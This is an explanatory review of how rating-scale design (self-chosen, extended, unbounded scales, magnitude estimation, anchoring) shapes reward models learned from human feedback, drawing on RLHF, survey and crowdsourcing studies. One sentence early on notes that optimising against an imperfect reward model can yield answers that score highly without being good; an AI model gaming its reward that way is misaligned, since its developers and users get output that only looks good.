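# How Self-Chosen and Extended Rating Scales Affect Reward Models Learned from Human Feedback

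## From a person's rating to a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour, such as a helpful answer from a chatbot or a steady walk by a simulated robot, but cannot write a formula for it. People cannot judge every output during training, so developers train a *reward model* on a limited set of human judgments to predict how good an output is. They then use its predictions as the reward for training the AI system. Distortions in the judgments can pass into the reward model and on into that system, and one possible source of distortion is the rating scale people use.

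*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a three-stage pipeline for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written. Next, people called *raters* score or compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model to these judgments. The reward model is often itself a language model, with a new final layer that produces a single number for each prompt and answer. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to increase the average predicted reward of its answers, minus a penalty for moving far from the first-stage model. The penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect, and training on its predictions alone may produce answers that score highly but are not good.

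The judgments in the second stage are usually pairwise comparisons. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from the public PRISM dataset, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for such data, links choices to rewards:

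probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If the rewards differ by one unit, the option with the higher reward has a 73% probability, and if they differ by two, 88%. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the probabilities depend only on the gap, adding 100 to every reward changes none of them, so comparisons alone cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale.

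Raters can also score outputs one at a time. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people watched single clips of a simulated robot and put each clip into one of several ordered *rating classes*, for instance from 0 for "very bad" to 3 for "very good". The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip and adds these up. Training moves the total toward the range for the class the rater chose.

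### What scores and comparisons can express

Suppose a rater compares two clips in which the robot falls over immediately. The rater can only call it a tie or pick the slightly less clumsy fall. Two clips of flawless walking would also tie. On a scale from 0 to 3, each fall would score 0 and each walk 3, so the scores show that the walks are better than the falls, which the two ties do not. White and colleagues give an example of what a comparison can't express: "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" They add that a plain comparison carries a single bit of information and leaves out how much better one clip is. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) makes the same case for ratings.

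How much the missing level matters depends on what the reward is for. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note that under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best system under the penalised objective. The missing level therefore matters little for a chatbot that only has to choose among answers to the same prompt, even if nobody knows whether all of them are poor, but it matters a good deal to a developer who wants to know how far a robot still is from acceptable walking.

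One advantage of comparisons is that a rater doesn't need a settled scale to make them. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, a 2018 paper on collecting numerical judgments, warns that annotators may not start with a well-calibrated scale for the task, and gives this as a reason to have them judge items in the context of others. Comparing is not necessarily easier, though, since participants in White and colleagues' study found it more demanding and more frustrating than rating.

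Comparisons are imperfect measurements too. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models raters with limited attention and shows that a near-even split between two answers may mean that the answers are hard to judge rather than that people find them equally good. The Bradley-Terry formula gives both cases the same small gap in reward.

Some formats lie in between. Raters can rank several outputs at once, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as more work for the rater but more informative than comparing a single pair. They can also grade a preference. Meta's Llama team had its raters choose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the team then merged the top two grades and discarded the rest when training Llama 3.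 In their own experiments, finer grades gave more accurate reward models. But grading brings back a scale, because each rater has to decide where "slightly better" ends and "better" begins. To address this, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response.

### The response function

Between an impression and a number lies a step that rating data do not show. A rater looks at an output, forms some sense of how good it is, and turns that sense into a grade. The *response function* is the rule for this last step:

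rating = f(perceived quality)

Economists who study happiness surveys call f the "reporting function", as Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) explain in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. Each rater has their own f. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a happiness scale from 0 to 100, on which one person's 70 may correspond to another's 80. A rater's f may also change from one moment to the next.

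Nearly all work on the subject assumes that f never falls as quality rises. If so, a rater who perceives one output as better than another cannot give it a lower score, though a coarse scale may give both the same score. Direct comparisons skip the conversion into scores, which is the main reason to expect them to be less sensitive to how people use scales.

The simplest form of f is a straight line:

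rating = offset + slope × quality + noise

The *offset* is the rater's baseline score, and the *slope* is how many points the score moves per unit of quality. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits this equation to each rater separately, using the output of a shared reward model in place of quality. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and two raters score out of 100. The first has an offset of 20 and a slope of 6, and the second has an offset of 50 and a slope of 3. An output of quality 2 gets 32 from the first rater and 56 from the second, while an output of quality 8 gets 68 and 74. The second rater looks more generous and also seems to see half as much difference between the two outputs.

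There is some evidence for the straight line. Benjamin and colleagues asked about 3,350 people to use a slider from 0 to 100 to answer questions designed to have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a straight-line transformation of everyone else's. This supports describing differences between people by an offset and a slope. It doesn't show that anyone's answers are a straight-line function of the underlying quantity, because everyone's scale might have the same curve. When Benjamin and colleagues asked again after a median of seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variance between people in slope had persisted, but only about half of the variance in offset.

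With only a few rating classes, the response function is more naturally described by a set of *cut-points*, the levels of quality at which the rater moves from one class to the next. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, illustrate this with age. If a survey offered only "child", "young adult", "middle-aged" and "elderly", a person of 45 might tick "elderly" in a country where life expectancy is low and "middle-aged" in one where it is high. Raters of outputs can differ in the same way. If one rater's cut-points between classes 0, 1 and 2 lie at quality 3 and 7, and another's at 5 and 9, both put an output of quality 6 in class 1, but the first rates outputs of quality 4 and 8 one class higher than the second does.

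Rasch models, which come from educational testing, add chance to the cut-points. In the version that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to ratings of hateful comments, the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives class k and not the class below it is, for a single survey question,

level of the item − severity of the rater − threshold for class k

When the expression equals zero, the two classes are equally likely. A severe rater needs to see more of the quality before giving any of the higher classes, so severity shifts all the thresholds together, much as an offset does. The gaps between thresholds are the same for every rater, so this form has no counterpart to a personal slope.

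Fitted thresholds can also show that people do not make all the distinctions a scale offers. The comments came from a corpus with 11,143 human raters, who answered a survey that included a five-answer question about genocide. According to Sachdeva and Boudol, the corpus's developers reduced the five answers to two after finding the thresholds badly calibrated.

### What the numbers mean

If a rater's cut-points are unknown, the grades 1, 2 and 3 give the order of the classes but not the distances between them. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called such a scale *ordinal*, meaning that any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. A relabelling preserves this property only if it multiplies every number by the same positive constant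 and then adds the same constant, of any sign, to each.

Suppose system P produces three outputs, all in the middle class, and system Q produces two in the bottom class and one in the top class. The table shows the effect of replacing the labels 1, 2, 3 with 1, 2, 10.

| Statement | Labels 1, 2, 3 | Labels 1, 2, 10 | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q's best output beats every output of P | 3 against 2 | 10 against 2 | Yes |
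| P has the higher median | 2 against 1 | 2 against 1 | Yes |
| Both steps between classes are equal | 1 and 1 | 1 and 8 | No |
| P has the higher mean | 2 against 1.67 | 2 against 4 | No |

Relabelling the classes 15, 25 and 35 would have kept all four statements true, because it stretches and shifts the scale evenly.

The last row is what matters for training, because reinforcement learning raises the *average* reward. If the reward model reproduces the first set of labels, training would favour behaviour like P's, which is consistently middling. If it reproduces the second set, training would favour Q's gamble, even though the rater's judgments are the same in both cases.

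Stevens held that taking means of ordinal data is strictly improper but conceded that it often leads to useful results. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) is more critical, warning that treating ordinal scores as interval data can reverse estimated effects and that collecting more data does not help. The best measurements come from Kaiser and Lepinteur, who found in experiments that people use wellbeing scales unevenly, but only mildly so. They then re-ran the analyses of 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results could change sign if the scale was relabelled in any way that preserved its order, but only about 20% could if the relabelling was no more uneven than people's actual use of the scale might plausibly be. Relative sizes were less reliable, and the estimated effect of unemployment relative to that of income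 could vary tenfold. The percentages may well be different for ratings of chatbot answers. Still, the direction of an effect seems much more reliable than its size, and a system trained to maximise average reward depends on sizes.

### Different scales or different opinions

Two raters may give an output different scores because they use the scale differently or because they disagree about how good the output is. The scores alone may not reveal which. Suppose two raters score three outputs from 1 to 5:

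| | Output X | Output Y | Output Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The two raters may perceive the same quality, with Rater 2's offset one point higher. Or they may use the scale identically, and Rater 2 may think better of all three answers because they are short and Rater 2 likes short answers. Both explanations fit the table exactly. Subtracting a point from Rater 2's scores would correct an artefact if the first is right, but delete an opinion if the second is. The slope is ambiguous in the same way. If Rater 2 had given 1, 3 and 5, the cause could have been a steeper response function or a stronger sense of the differences between the answers.

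A common remedy is to standardise the ratings by rescaling each person's scores to the same average and spread. Benjamin and colleagues object that this confounds scale use with real differences in what people are reporting. Fitted slopes need similar care because, in Raj's equation, a rater whose taste differs from the shared reward model will tend to get a low slope even if they use the whole scale.

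If Rater 2 had given 4, 3 and 2, no pair of rising response functions could have produced both rows from the same perceptions. We could then conclude from the scores alone that the raters disagreed about quality or that one of them had made mistakes. We can conclude much less when the raters' scores put the items in the same order, as the table shows. Learning more requires information from outside the scores, such as items whose level is known to be the same for everyone. The method of King and colleagues is based on this idea.

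Pooling the scores discards any clues about whether raters differ in offset or in taste. Suppose three outputs each receive one 1 and one 5. One rater may have given every 1 and the other every 5, which looks like a difference in offset, or the raters may have swapped places from output to output, which looks like a difference in taste. Each output averages 3 either way. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports the same problem in emotion labels, where very different sets of annotations can produce the same pooled distribution, and recommends recording who gave each label.

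### Fixed, self-chosen and unbounded scales

On a *fixed scale*, the researcher sets the number of rating classes or the two endpoints in advance. On a *self-chosen scale*, the rater chooses the number of classes and, in the method of Kharyal and colleagues, may add or merge classes while rating. On an *unbounded scale*, the rater may use any number. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, note that the rater can therefore always place a new item above or below everything seen so far.

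The self-chosen scale resembles an older scale from survey research, the "self-anchoring" scale. Respondents name the most extreme examples they know, such as their most liberal and most conservative friends, and place themselves between the two. King and colleagues caution that this often makes answers less reliable, and that people who know different extremes still end up with mismatched scales.

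A long fixed scale usually leaves raters room to score new items above or below earlier ones. When crowdworkers judged the relevance of documents from 0 to 100, the ends of the scale seem to have constrained them in only about one case in ten, according to *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020). Raters can run out of room much sooner with three classes, because a rater who gives the top class to the first decent output has no higher class left for a better one.

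## Scales that raters choose and extend

Kharyal and colleagues ran a user study of their method for training reward models on ratings, in which raters could add a class if they had none left for an unusually good or bad output. Eight people, seven of whom had a background in computing, watched clips of two simulated robots. Reacher is an arm that has to bring its tip to a red target and keep it there, and Hopper is a single leg that has to hop forward without falling. Seven people rated 159 clips of Reacher and six rated 115 clips of Hopper, so five people rated both.

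Raters chose how many classes to use, with a minimum of two. The instructions mentioned 0 to 1 and 0 to 9 as possible scales. If a clip looked worse than one that already had the lowest rating, the rater could give it a lower rating, such as −1. Raters could also replay clips and skip any they felt unsure about.

Raters ended up with scales of between 4 and 12 classes. The reported averages are 6.22 classes for Reacher and 6.57 for Hopper. (The class counts of seven raters cannot average 6.22, and those of six cannot average 6.57, so these figures probably cover a slightly different group of people.) Raters used their classes unevenly, and some put only a single clip in a class. Kharyal and colleagues trained each reward model on a random 100 of a rater's ratings, so a class with one Reacher clip out of 159, such as one a rater might add for a single terrible clip, has a 37% chance of being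 missing from the sample.

Raters often gave different grades to clips that had earned similar scores under the robot's built-in reward function. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people have preferences the built-in reward leaves out. They may be right, but a rater whose scale changed during the session would produce the same pattern.

Participants found the work easy, averaging 2.05 on a workload questionnaire scored from 1 (low) to 7 (high), though the first three participants did not fill it in. Nobody rated on a fixed scale for comparison, so we can't tell whether choosing a scale makes rating easier or harder.

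### How much freedom the raters had

The raters had less freedom than the instructions suggest, because they first read guidance on what counted as good and bad behaviour. For Hopper, the guidance listed four steps from worst to best: falling immediately, standing briefly before falling, hopping once, and hopping several times in a row. The guidance for Reacher also had four steps, from never approaching the target to staying near it throughout. Every rater used at least four classes. This may be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if the raters took the four steps as a starting scale and then added finer grades.

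Raters could also try as many practice clips as they liked, which let them see how badly and how well the robots could perform before their ratings counted. A rater who has already seen the worst falls has little reason to add a class later.

Surprises were rarer still because the clips came in random order. Kharyal and colleagues recorded each robot over a whole training run and drew clips from the run at random, so early clips were no worse on average than late ones. If no two clips are equally good, the tenth clip has a 1 in 10 chance of being the worst so far, and the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance. Adding up these chances shows that a rater of 159 clips can expect only about two new worst clips and two new best ones after the twentieth.

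When a developer collects ratings while a robot is still learning, however, the robot improves and new best clips may keep arriving throughout the work. Kharyal and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, but a computer program supplied the ratings. The human study therefore provides little evidence about how people extend their scales when they most need to.

### Four ways to change a scale

A scale can change in several ways besides gaining a class. Suppose a rater uses classes 0, 1 and 2, with cut-points at quality 3 and 7, and has already graded clips A, B, C and D, of quality 2, 4, 6 and 8. Clip E then arrives, with a quality of only 0.5. The table shows each clip's grade under the original scale and after each of four changes.

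| Scale | Cut-points | A (2) | B (4) | C (6) | D (8) | E (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Add −1 at the bottom | 1, 3, 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Insert 1.5 in the middle | 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Merge 0 into 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Move the cut-points | 5, 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Scale extension* means adding a class above the current top or below the current bottom while the old classes keep their meaning, so the grades of A, B, C and D remain correct.

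Inserting a class in the middle of a scale makes some old grades outdated. Clip C received a 1 and now belongs in the new class, but the data don't distinguish it from B, so the rater would have to review every clip in class 1. A rater who uses whole numbers would also have to renumber every class above the new one, because there is no whole number between 1 and 2.

Merging doesn't require rating anything again, because anyone can change the old 0s to 1s. However, A and B now have the same grade.

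The last row is an example of *recalibration*, a change in what an existing class stands for. This is the hardest change to notice because the rater still uses 0, 1 and 2. The rater would now grade B and D one class lower than their recorded grades, and nothing in the data shows when the change happened.

In Kharyal and colleagues' other experiments, a program supplied the ratings. It could extend and merge its scale without any of these ambiguities because it graded each clip by the reward the clip had actually earned. For one walking robot, it used 16 classes for the first 40 ratings and 10 after that. The classes for rewards of 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30, for instance, became a single class for 0 to 30. Kharyal and colleagues liken such changes to the way people adjust their internal standards. But people may also shift the boundaries between classes, which the program never did.

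### Whether a 0 stays a 0

Adding a grade below 0 changes what 0 means. While 0 is the lowest grade, it covers everything below quality 3, however bad. Adding −1 gives 0 a lower limit, which is quality 1 in the table. The rater added −1 because clip E was worse than every earlier clip. If the new limit is below the quality of all the earlier clips, the 0s already given are still correct.

But the rater may put the edge somewhere else. After seeing E fall over at once, the rater might decide to reserve −1 for all quick falls, including some already rated 0. If the edge is at 2.5, clip A would now get −1, so its recorded 0 is out of date. The rater has then extended the scale and recalibrated class 0 in the same step. Kharyal and colleagues told raters when they could go lower, but not where the new class should begin.

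The numbers may also affect what the classes mean. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, in *Rating Scales*, asked German adults to rate their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some saw the points numbered from 0 to 10 and others from −5 to 5. On the first version, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5, but only 13% chose one of the equivalent numbers, −5 to 0, on the second. People may be reluctant to give themselves a negative score, or they may read the bottom of the scale differently, taking 0 to mean a lack of success and −5 to mean failure.

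Either explanation would matter when raters extend a scale downwards. If they are reluctant to use negative numbers, they would leave some of the worst clips in class 0. If the numbers change the meaning of the grades, a 0 might mean "worst" at first and drift toward "neutral" once raters add negative grades. This is only an extrapolation, since Schwarz and colleagues compared different people using different scales, and people may be less reluctant to give a negative score to a robot than to themselves. Showing raters some of the clips they had graded 0 again after they had added −1 would test this directly, but Kharyal and colleagues did not do so.

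### Magnitude estimation

Adding classes lets a rater mark a clip as worse than all the others, but a step from 0 to −1 doesn't show how much worse. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had earlier distinguished ordinal from interval scales, proposed *magnitude estimation*, which has no classes. People give each item any positive number, in proportion to how strong it seems. If one light gets a 10, a light that looks twice as bright should get a 20. In some versions the experimenter sets the number for a reference item, and in others people choose their own first number.

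Stevens used the method to study how sensation depends on physical intensity, and he concluded that the relation is a power law:

perceived intensity = k × (physical intensity)^a

The constant k depends on the units, and the exponent a determines the shape of the curve. Experiments usually give an exponent of about a third or slightly less for brightness. With an exponent of one third, a light has to be eight times as intense to look twice as bright. The exponent for redness is about 1.7, so perceived redness grows faster than physical redness.

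If people answer in proportion, their numbers carry more information than grades do. Scores of 50 and 10 would mean that one item seems five times as strong as the other, which ordered classes cannot express. But there has long been doubt about whether people do this. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* (Mertens, Mertens and Lerche, 2021) lists several earlier criticisms, including that experiments on loudness have produced exponents from 0.24 to 0.85, and that in some studies the power law fitted the average of a group but not the individuals.

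Their own experiments test whether people can follow the instructions. Twenty people compared grey rectangles with a reference rectangle that had a value of 10. They gave higher numbers to brighter rectangles in one condition and to darker ones in the other. Someone who thinks in ratios should give equivalent answers in both, because a 20 for "twice as dark" means the same as a 5 for "half as bright". Instead, people gave more extreme ratios for the same rectangles when the scale put them below 10 than when it put them above 10.

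Mertens and colleagues explain this by the scale's asymmetry, since it has only ten points below the reference and no limit above it. A rectangle that looks a tenth as bright as the reference should get a 1, and one that looks ten times as bright should get a 100. A rater who thinks in differences sees the first answer as 9 points from the reference and the second as 90, and so will readily go down to 1 but hesitate to go up to 100.

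A second experiment, with 34 people, removed the lopsidedness. One group said whether a rectangle was brighter or darker than the reference, then gave a number above 10 in either case. The exponent was 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the standard method, and a straight line now fit the answers better than a power law. Another 19 people answered the brighter-or-darker question and then used the standard method. Their exponent was 0.42, so the extra question does not explain the difference. An experiment with 36 people and shades of red gave similar results. The groups were small and mostly students, but all the experiments suggest that many people do not think in ratios even when instructed to.

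On a scale that allows only positive numbers, a rater who has given a 0.5 can always give a worse output a 0.25 and an even worse one a 0.1. But a rater who thinks in differences may feel that there is hardly any room left above zero. A scale that allows negative numbers avoids this problem, because the rater can go from 0 to −1 and then to −2.

### Free scales against fixed ones

In *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues used magnitude estimation to have 1,481 crowdworkers judge how relevant documents were to a search request. Workers practised by estimating the lengths of three lines, then judged documents in groups of eight. They could use any number above zero, and the researchers told them that "there will always be a larger number than the largest you use". The workers made more than 50,000 judgments of 4,269 documents.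 On average, their scores ranked documents in the same order as experts' grades. Although the range was unlimited, about 99.5% of the scores were between 0.001 and 100, and workers especially favoured 1, 2, 5 and 10.

*Cheap IR Evaluation* describes a repeat of the experiment with the same documents and a slider from 0 to 100. These scores agreed better with the experts' judgments than the unbounded ones did, and they kept this advantage when fewer workers judged each document. Workers again favored round numbers. Multiples of ten made up 60% of the scores, and 0 and 100 alone made up 41%.

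Most of the cases where the ends of the slider might have restricted workers were at the bottom. In 12,759 cases, a worker gave a 0 after already giving one in the same group, and could have wanted to go lower. Workers repeated the top score in only 2,380 cases. Many of the repeated 0s may be genuine ties, because most of the documents were irrelevant to the search, and the earlier estimate of one constrained judgment in ten allows for that. But each group had just eight documents, while Kharyal and colleagues' raters saw more than 100 clips of each robot. With that many items, a rater using a fixed scale has many more chances to need a score beyond its ends.

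Workers also took some time to learn an unfamiliar scale. On each worker's first group of documents, magnitude estimation was slower than the slider throughout. Across all groups, it was slower for the first five documents and faster after that. The differences were only a few seconds, so speed is little reason to prefer either method.

Other comparisons show smaller differences. *On the effect of relevance scales in crowdsourcing relevance assessments* (Roitero, Maddalena and Mizzaro, 2021) compared magnitude estimation with scales of 2, 4 and 100 levels. Workers agreed with experts about equally on all four scales, and agreed more with each other on the finer ones.

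Soprano, Tapu and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnitude of Truth*, found the opposite on that last point. Their workers judged the truthfulness of 120 political statements by magnitude estimation, and they compared the results with earlier judgments of the same statements on a six-level scale. Agreement among workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.15 for magnitude estimation and 0.29 for the six-level scale. A single worker's magnitude estimate also matched the experts' six-level verdict less often, 24% of the time against 29%. Most of the gap disappeared when Soprano and colleagues pooled the ten judgments of each statement. The pooled scores separated true from false statements with 80% accuracy for magnitude estimation and 83% for the six-level scale.

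The results for single workers may be more relevant to reward models than the pooled ones. Kharyal and colleagues trained each reward model on the ratings of one person, who rated each clip once, so no other ratings of a clip could average out the noise. Soprano and colleagues found that the six-level scale agreed better with the experts when each statement had only one to three judgments, but found no significant difference with four or more.

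People can also rate something continuously as it happens. Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2019), in *PAGAN*, asked 36 people to track the emotional intensity of three two-minute videos by pressing keys that moved a marker up or down. One tool had no upper or lower limit and drew the marker's whole history as a line. Another had fixed limits, and the marker's earlier positions faded from view. A third recorded only whether the intensity had gone up or down.

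Krippendorff's alpha was slightly higher for the unbounded tool than for the bounded one on a gameplay video (0.20 against 0.19) and a television trailer (0.18 against 0.12). It was close to zero for both tools on a conversation with an angry virtual character. With about ten recordings for each combination of tool and video, these differences are too small to be strong evidence that either tool is better. The unbounded tool received 16 of the 29 votes for most intuitive, but people may have liked seeing the full history rather than having no limits.

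The trailer does illustrate a use for unbounded ratings, because people agreed to some extent on when it became more intense, though not on how intense it was. The alpha of 0.18 comes from comparing when each person's line rose and fell. When Melhart and colleagues compared the height of the lines instead, alpha dropped to −0.02, even though they had already stretched each line to the same minimum and maximum.

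### Making free scores comparable

A free scale means that a rater never runs out of numbers, but the numbers of different raters no longer match. Before anyone can pool them, they need *normalising*, or converting to a common scale. Maddalena and colleagues used geometric means, which for four numbers is the fourth root of their product:

new score = old score × (geometric mean of all scores for the topic / geometric mean of the worker's scores in the group)

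Suppose one worker gives four documents scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives the same documents 10, 20, 30 and 40. The workers' geometric means are 2.2 and 22, and the geometric mean of all eight scores is 7. Dividing each score by its worker's geometric mean and multiplying by 7 turns both sets into 3.2, 6.3, 9.5 and 12.6. This preserves the ratios within each set, so the last document still has four times the score of the first.

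This removes only a constant multiplier. A third worker who gave 1, 4, 9 and 16 would still look different from the other two, even if all three had the same impressions. The method also assumes that workers saw documents of similar quality. If one worker got much better documents, the correction would wrongly lower that worker's scores. To limit this problem, Maddalena and colleagues included in every group of eight one document that experts had judged highly relevant and one judged irrelevant.

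Geometric means don't work on scales that include zero or negative numbers, which rules them out for many self-chosen scales. Soprano and colleagues used a simpler method, rescaling each worker's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 5. They then separated true from false statements with 80% accuracy when they combined the scores using a weighted average. Accuracy was 57% with a geometric mean, because a single 0 makes the geometric mean 0.

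When raters can extend their scales, stretching scores to common ends can change the scores of clips they have already rated. For the earlier rater with classes 0, 1 and 2, stretching the scale to run from 0 to 1 turns the classes into 0, 0.5 and 1. If the rater then gives one dreadful clip a −1, the classes −1, 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Every earlier clip below the top class gains points, although the rater has not changed their mind about any of them. A second rater who has the same standards but never sees a dreadful clip keeps the old values, so the two now seem to disagree about a middling clip. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate reward models for each person. They published the ratings without rescaling and warn that comparing the raw numbers of different raters may be inappropriate.

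## How the first examples set the scale

Raters start grading before they know what the later items will be like. Suppose the first clip of a hopping robot shows two clumsy hops, and the rater gives it a 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. If most of the next hundred clips show falls, two clumsy hops are good by comparison. The rater could start giving such clips a 2, but may well stick to 1. *Anchoring* is the lasting influence of early examples on later ratings. The term also covers the influence of a number that raters see at the start, such as the score of a reference answer.

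A shared reference number pulls raters in the same direction, so it may bring their ratings closer together. Early examples are more likely to make ratings diverge, because raters who see the items in different random orders start with different examples. The previous item can also affect a rating, but this influence changes with each new item and doesn't necessarily shift the scale permanently.

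### Building categories from a few items

In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) studied how well people can set up five ordered categories after seeing only a few items. They first simulated three simple methods for sorting numbers. In the "first five" method, each of the first five numbers becomes the prototype for one category, and every later number joins the category with the nearest prototype. In the "four boundaries" method, the first four numbers become the cut-points between categories. The "highest and lowest" method uses the extremes of the first 5, 10 or 20 numbers as prototypes for the end categories and spaces the other three prototypes evenly between them.

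Suppose the first five numbers are 35, 12, 60, 30 and 90, and a later one is 40. The methods all start from these five but put the 40 in different categories.

| Method | Cut-points | Category of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First five | 21, 32.5, 47.5, 75 | 3 |
| Four boundaries | 12, 30, 35, 60 | 4 |
| Highest and lowest of five | 21.75, 41.25, 60.75, 80.25 | 2 |

Each simulated run sorted 30 numbers, and Zhang and colleagues ran each version 5,000 times. They measured how far the count in each category differed from its long-run average. With only 30 numbers, even a method that starts with ideal categories has some error. The first-five method had almost twice that much error, and the method that used the highest and lowest of ten numbers had about 1.5 times as much as the ideal categories. Using 20 numbers instead of ten hardly reduced the error.

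The four-boundaries method had the largest errors. When all numbers in the range were equally likely, it put an ideal average of six numbers in each category, but the standard deviation was above five, so a single run could easily leave one category almost empty and overfill another.

People can revise their categories, which the simulated methods never did. In the first experiment, 27 people sorted whole numbers into five bins, in nine blocks of 30 numbers. Some blocks had numbers up to 40 and others up to 1,000 or more. The numbers were spread evenly, bunched in the middle or bunched at the low end. The screen showed each bin's average and count, and people had to try to finish with the averages in rising order. Another 26 people did the same with arcs of a circle.

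The number of items in a bin after five trials correlated with the number after 30. The correlations for the five bins ranged from 0.38 to 0.62 for whole numbers and from 0.62 to 0.76 for arcs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early categories often persisted.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first five items are also among the 30. If people sorted each item independently of the ones before, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of √(5/30), or 0.41. Two of the five correlations for whole numbers are slightly below that. The correlations for arcs are well above it, but they combine blocks of mostly small arcs with blocks of mostly large ones. Someone who sees large arcs throughout a block will use the upper bins both early and late, even if the first arcs don't affect how they sort the rest.

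The average item in each bin was also similar after 5, 10 and 30 trials, which suggests that people settled on workable categories quickly. But the experiments cannot show how much the first items mattered. Testing that would require giving people different first items followed by the same later ones, and Zhang and colleagues caution that they did not vary the order systematically. They add that some people may have kept an unsatisfactory scheme because they were unwilling to change it. If so, making old grades easier to revise might help.

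Ratings of sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, provide more direct evidence. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) compared annotators who started with a carefully chosen set of reviews, a random set or no such set. The chosen set substantially reduced the average error, which suggests that the reviews people see first have a lasting influence on their ratings.

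An early anchor may do little harm to a reward model trained on one person's ratings if the scale doesn't change afterward, since the same response function produced all the grades. Combining ratings from several people is riskier. A rater who first saw several falls might give a robot that merely stands a 2, while one who first saw good hops might give it a 0. The reward model would then learn from conflicting grades, even if both raters perceived the same quality.

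### Keeping extreme grades in reserve

The people in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment were slow to use the ends of their scale. After five numbers, 47% of the end bins were empty, compared with 30% of the middle ones. If people had put each number in a bin chosen at random, about 33% of both would have been empty. Part of the gap may come from the choice of numbers, because very high numbers were rare in two thirds of the blocks and very low numbers were rare in one third.

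The total number of empty bins is less informative. After five numbers, at least one bin was empty in 234 of the 243 blocks, but five numbers can fill five bins only if each bin gets exactly one. Random sorting would do this about 4% of the time, and people did it in 9 blocks, also about 4%. The number of blocks with an empty bin fell to 137 after ten numbers and 19 after 30, so people eventually filled most of the bins they had left empty.

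Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) argue in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that judges show such caution because they want to be consistent. If a professor gives the first student of the day an A and the next student does far better, the professor can only give another A, so the same grade covers two very different performances. A first grade of B would have left room above it. On this account, judges avoid extreme grades until they know how good and how bad the performances will get, which hurts good performers who go first and helps bad ones.

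Data from outside the laboratory fit this account. In 1,836 matches of Germany's top soccer league, referees gave far fewer yellow cards in the first 15 minutes than in later periods. On a television cooking contest, the Monday host won much less often than the others over 210 weeks, although hosts were assigned to days at random. Unkelbach and Memmert acknowledge that play may be gentler early in a match and that producers may schedule the best hosts last.

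Experiments can rule out such explanations. In one experiment, referees watched ten fouls that experts had chosen as borderline cases for a yellow card. Referees who saw the fouls as a series, in the order of a match, gave a card 36.4% of the time, compared with 47.3% for those who judged each foul on its own, in random order.

Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012), in *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, tested whether merely expecting more performances makes people cautious. Everyone judged the same gymnastics performance as "bad", "average" or "good". Of the 21 people who expected to judge only that one, 12 chose "bad" or "good", compared with 5 of the 20 who expected to judge eight. Nobody had seen an earlier performance, so comparisons with one cannot explain the difference. The groups were small, though, and a few different answers would have changed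 the result.

In another pair of experiments, 85 students and 16 professors graded videos of real oral exams. Each judge graded six exams, and the researchers varied whether a good or a poor one came first or fifth. Good exams received an A 11.5% of the time when they came fifth, but never when they came first. Poor exams received an F 30.6% of the time when they came fifth and 22.4% of the time when they came first.

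Poor exams got lower marks later, which helps to separate this account from a simpler one, that judges become more generous with time. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports that pattern for dance competitions, university grades and short stories, but growing generosity would explain only why good exams got higher marks later.

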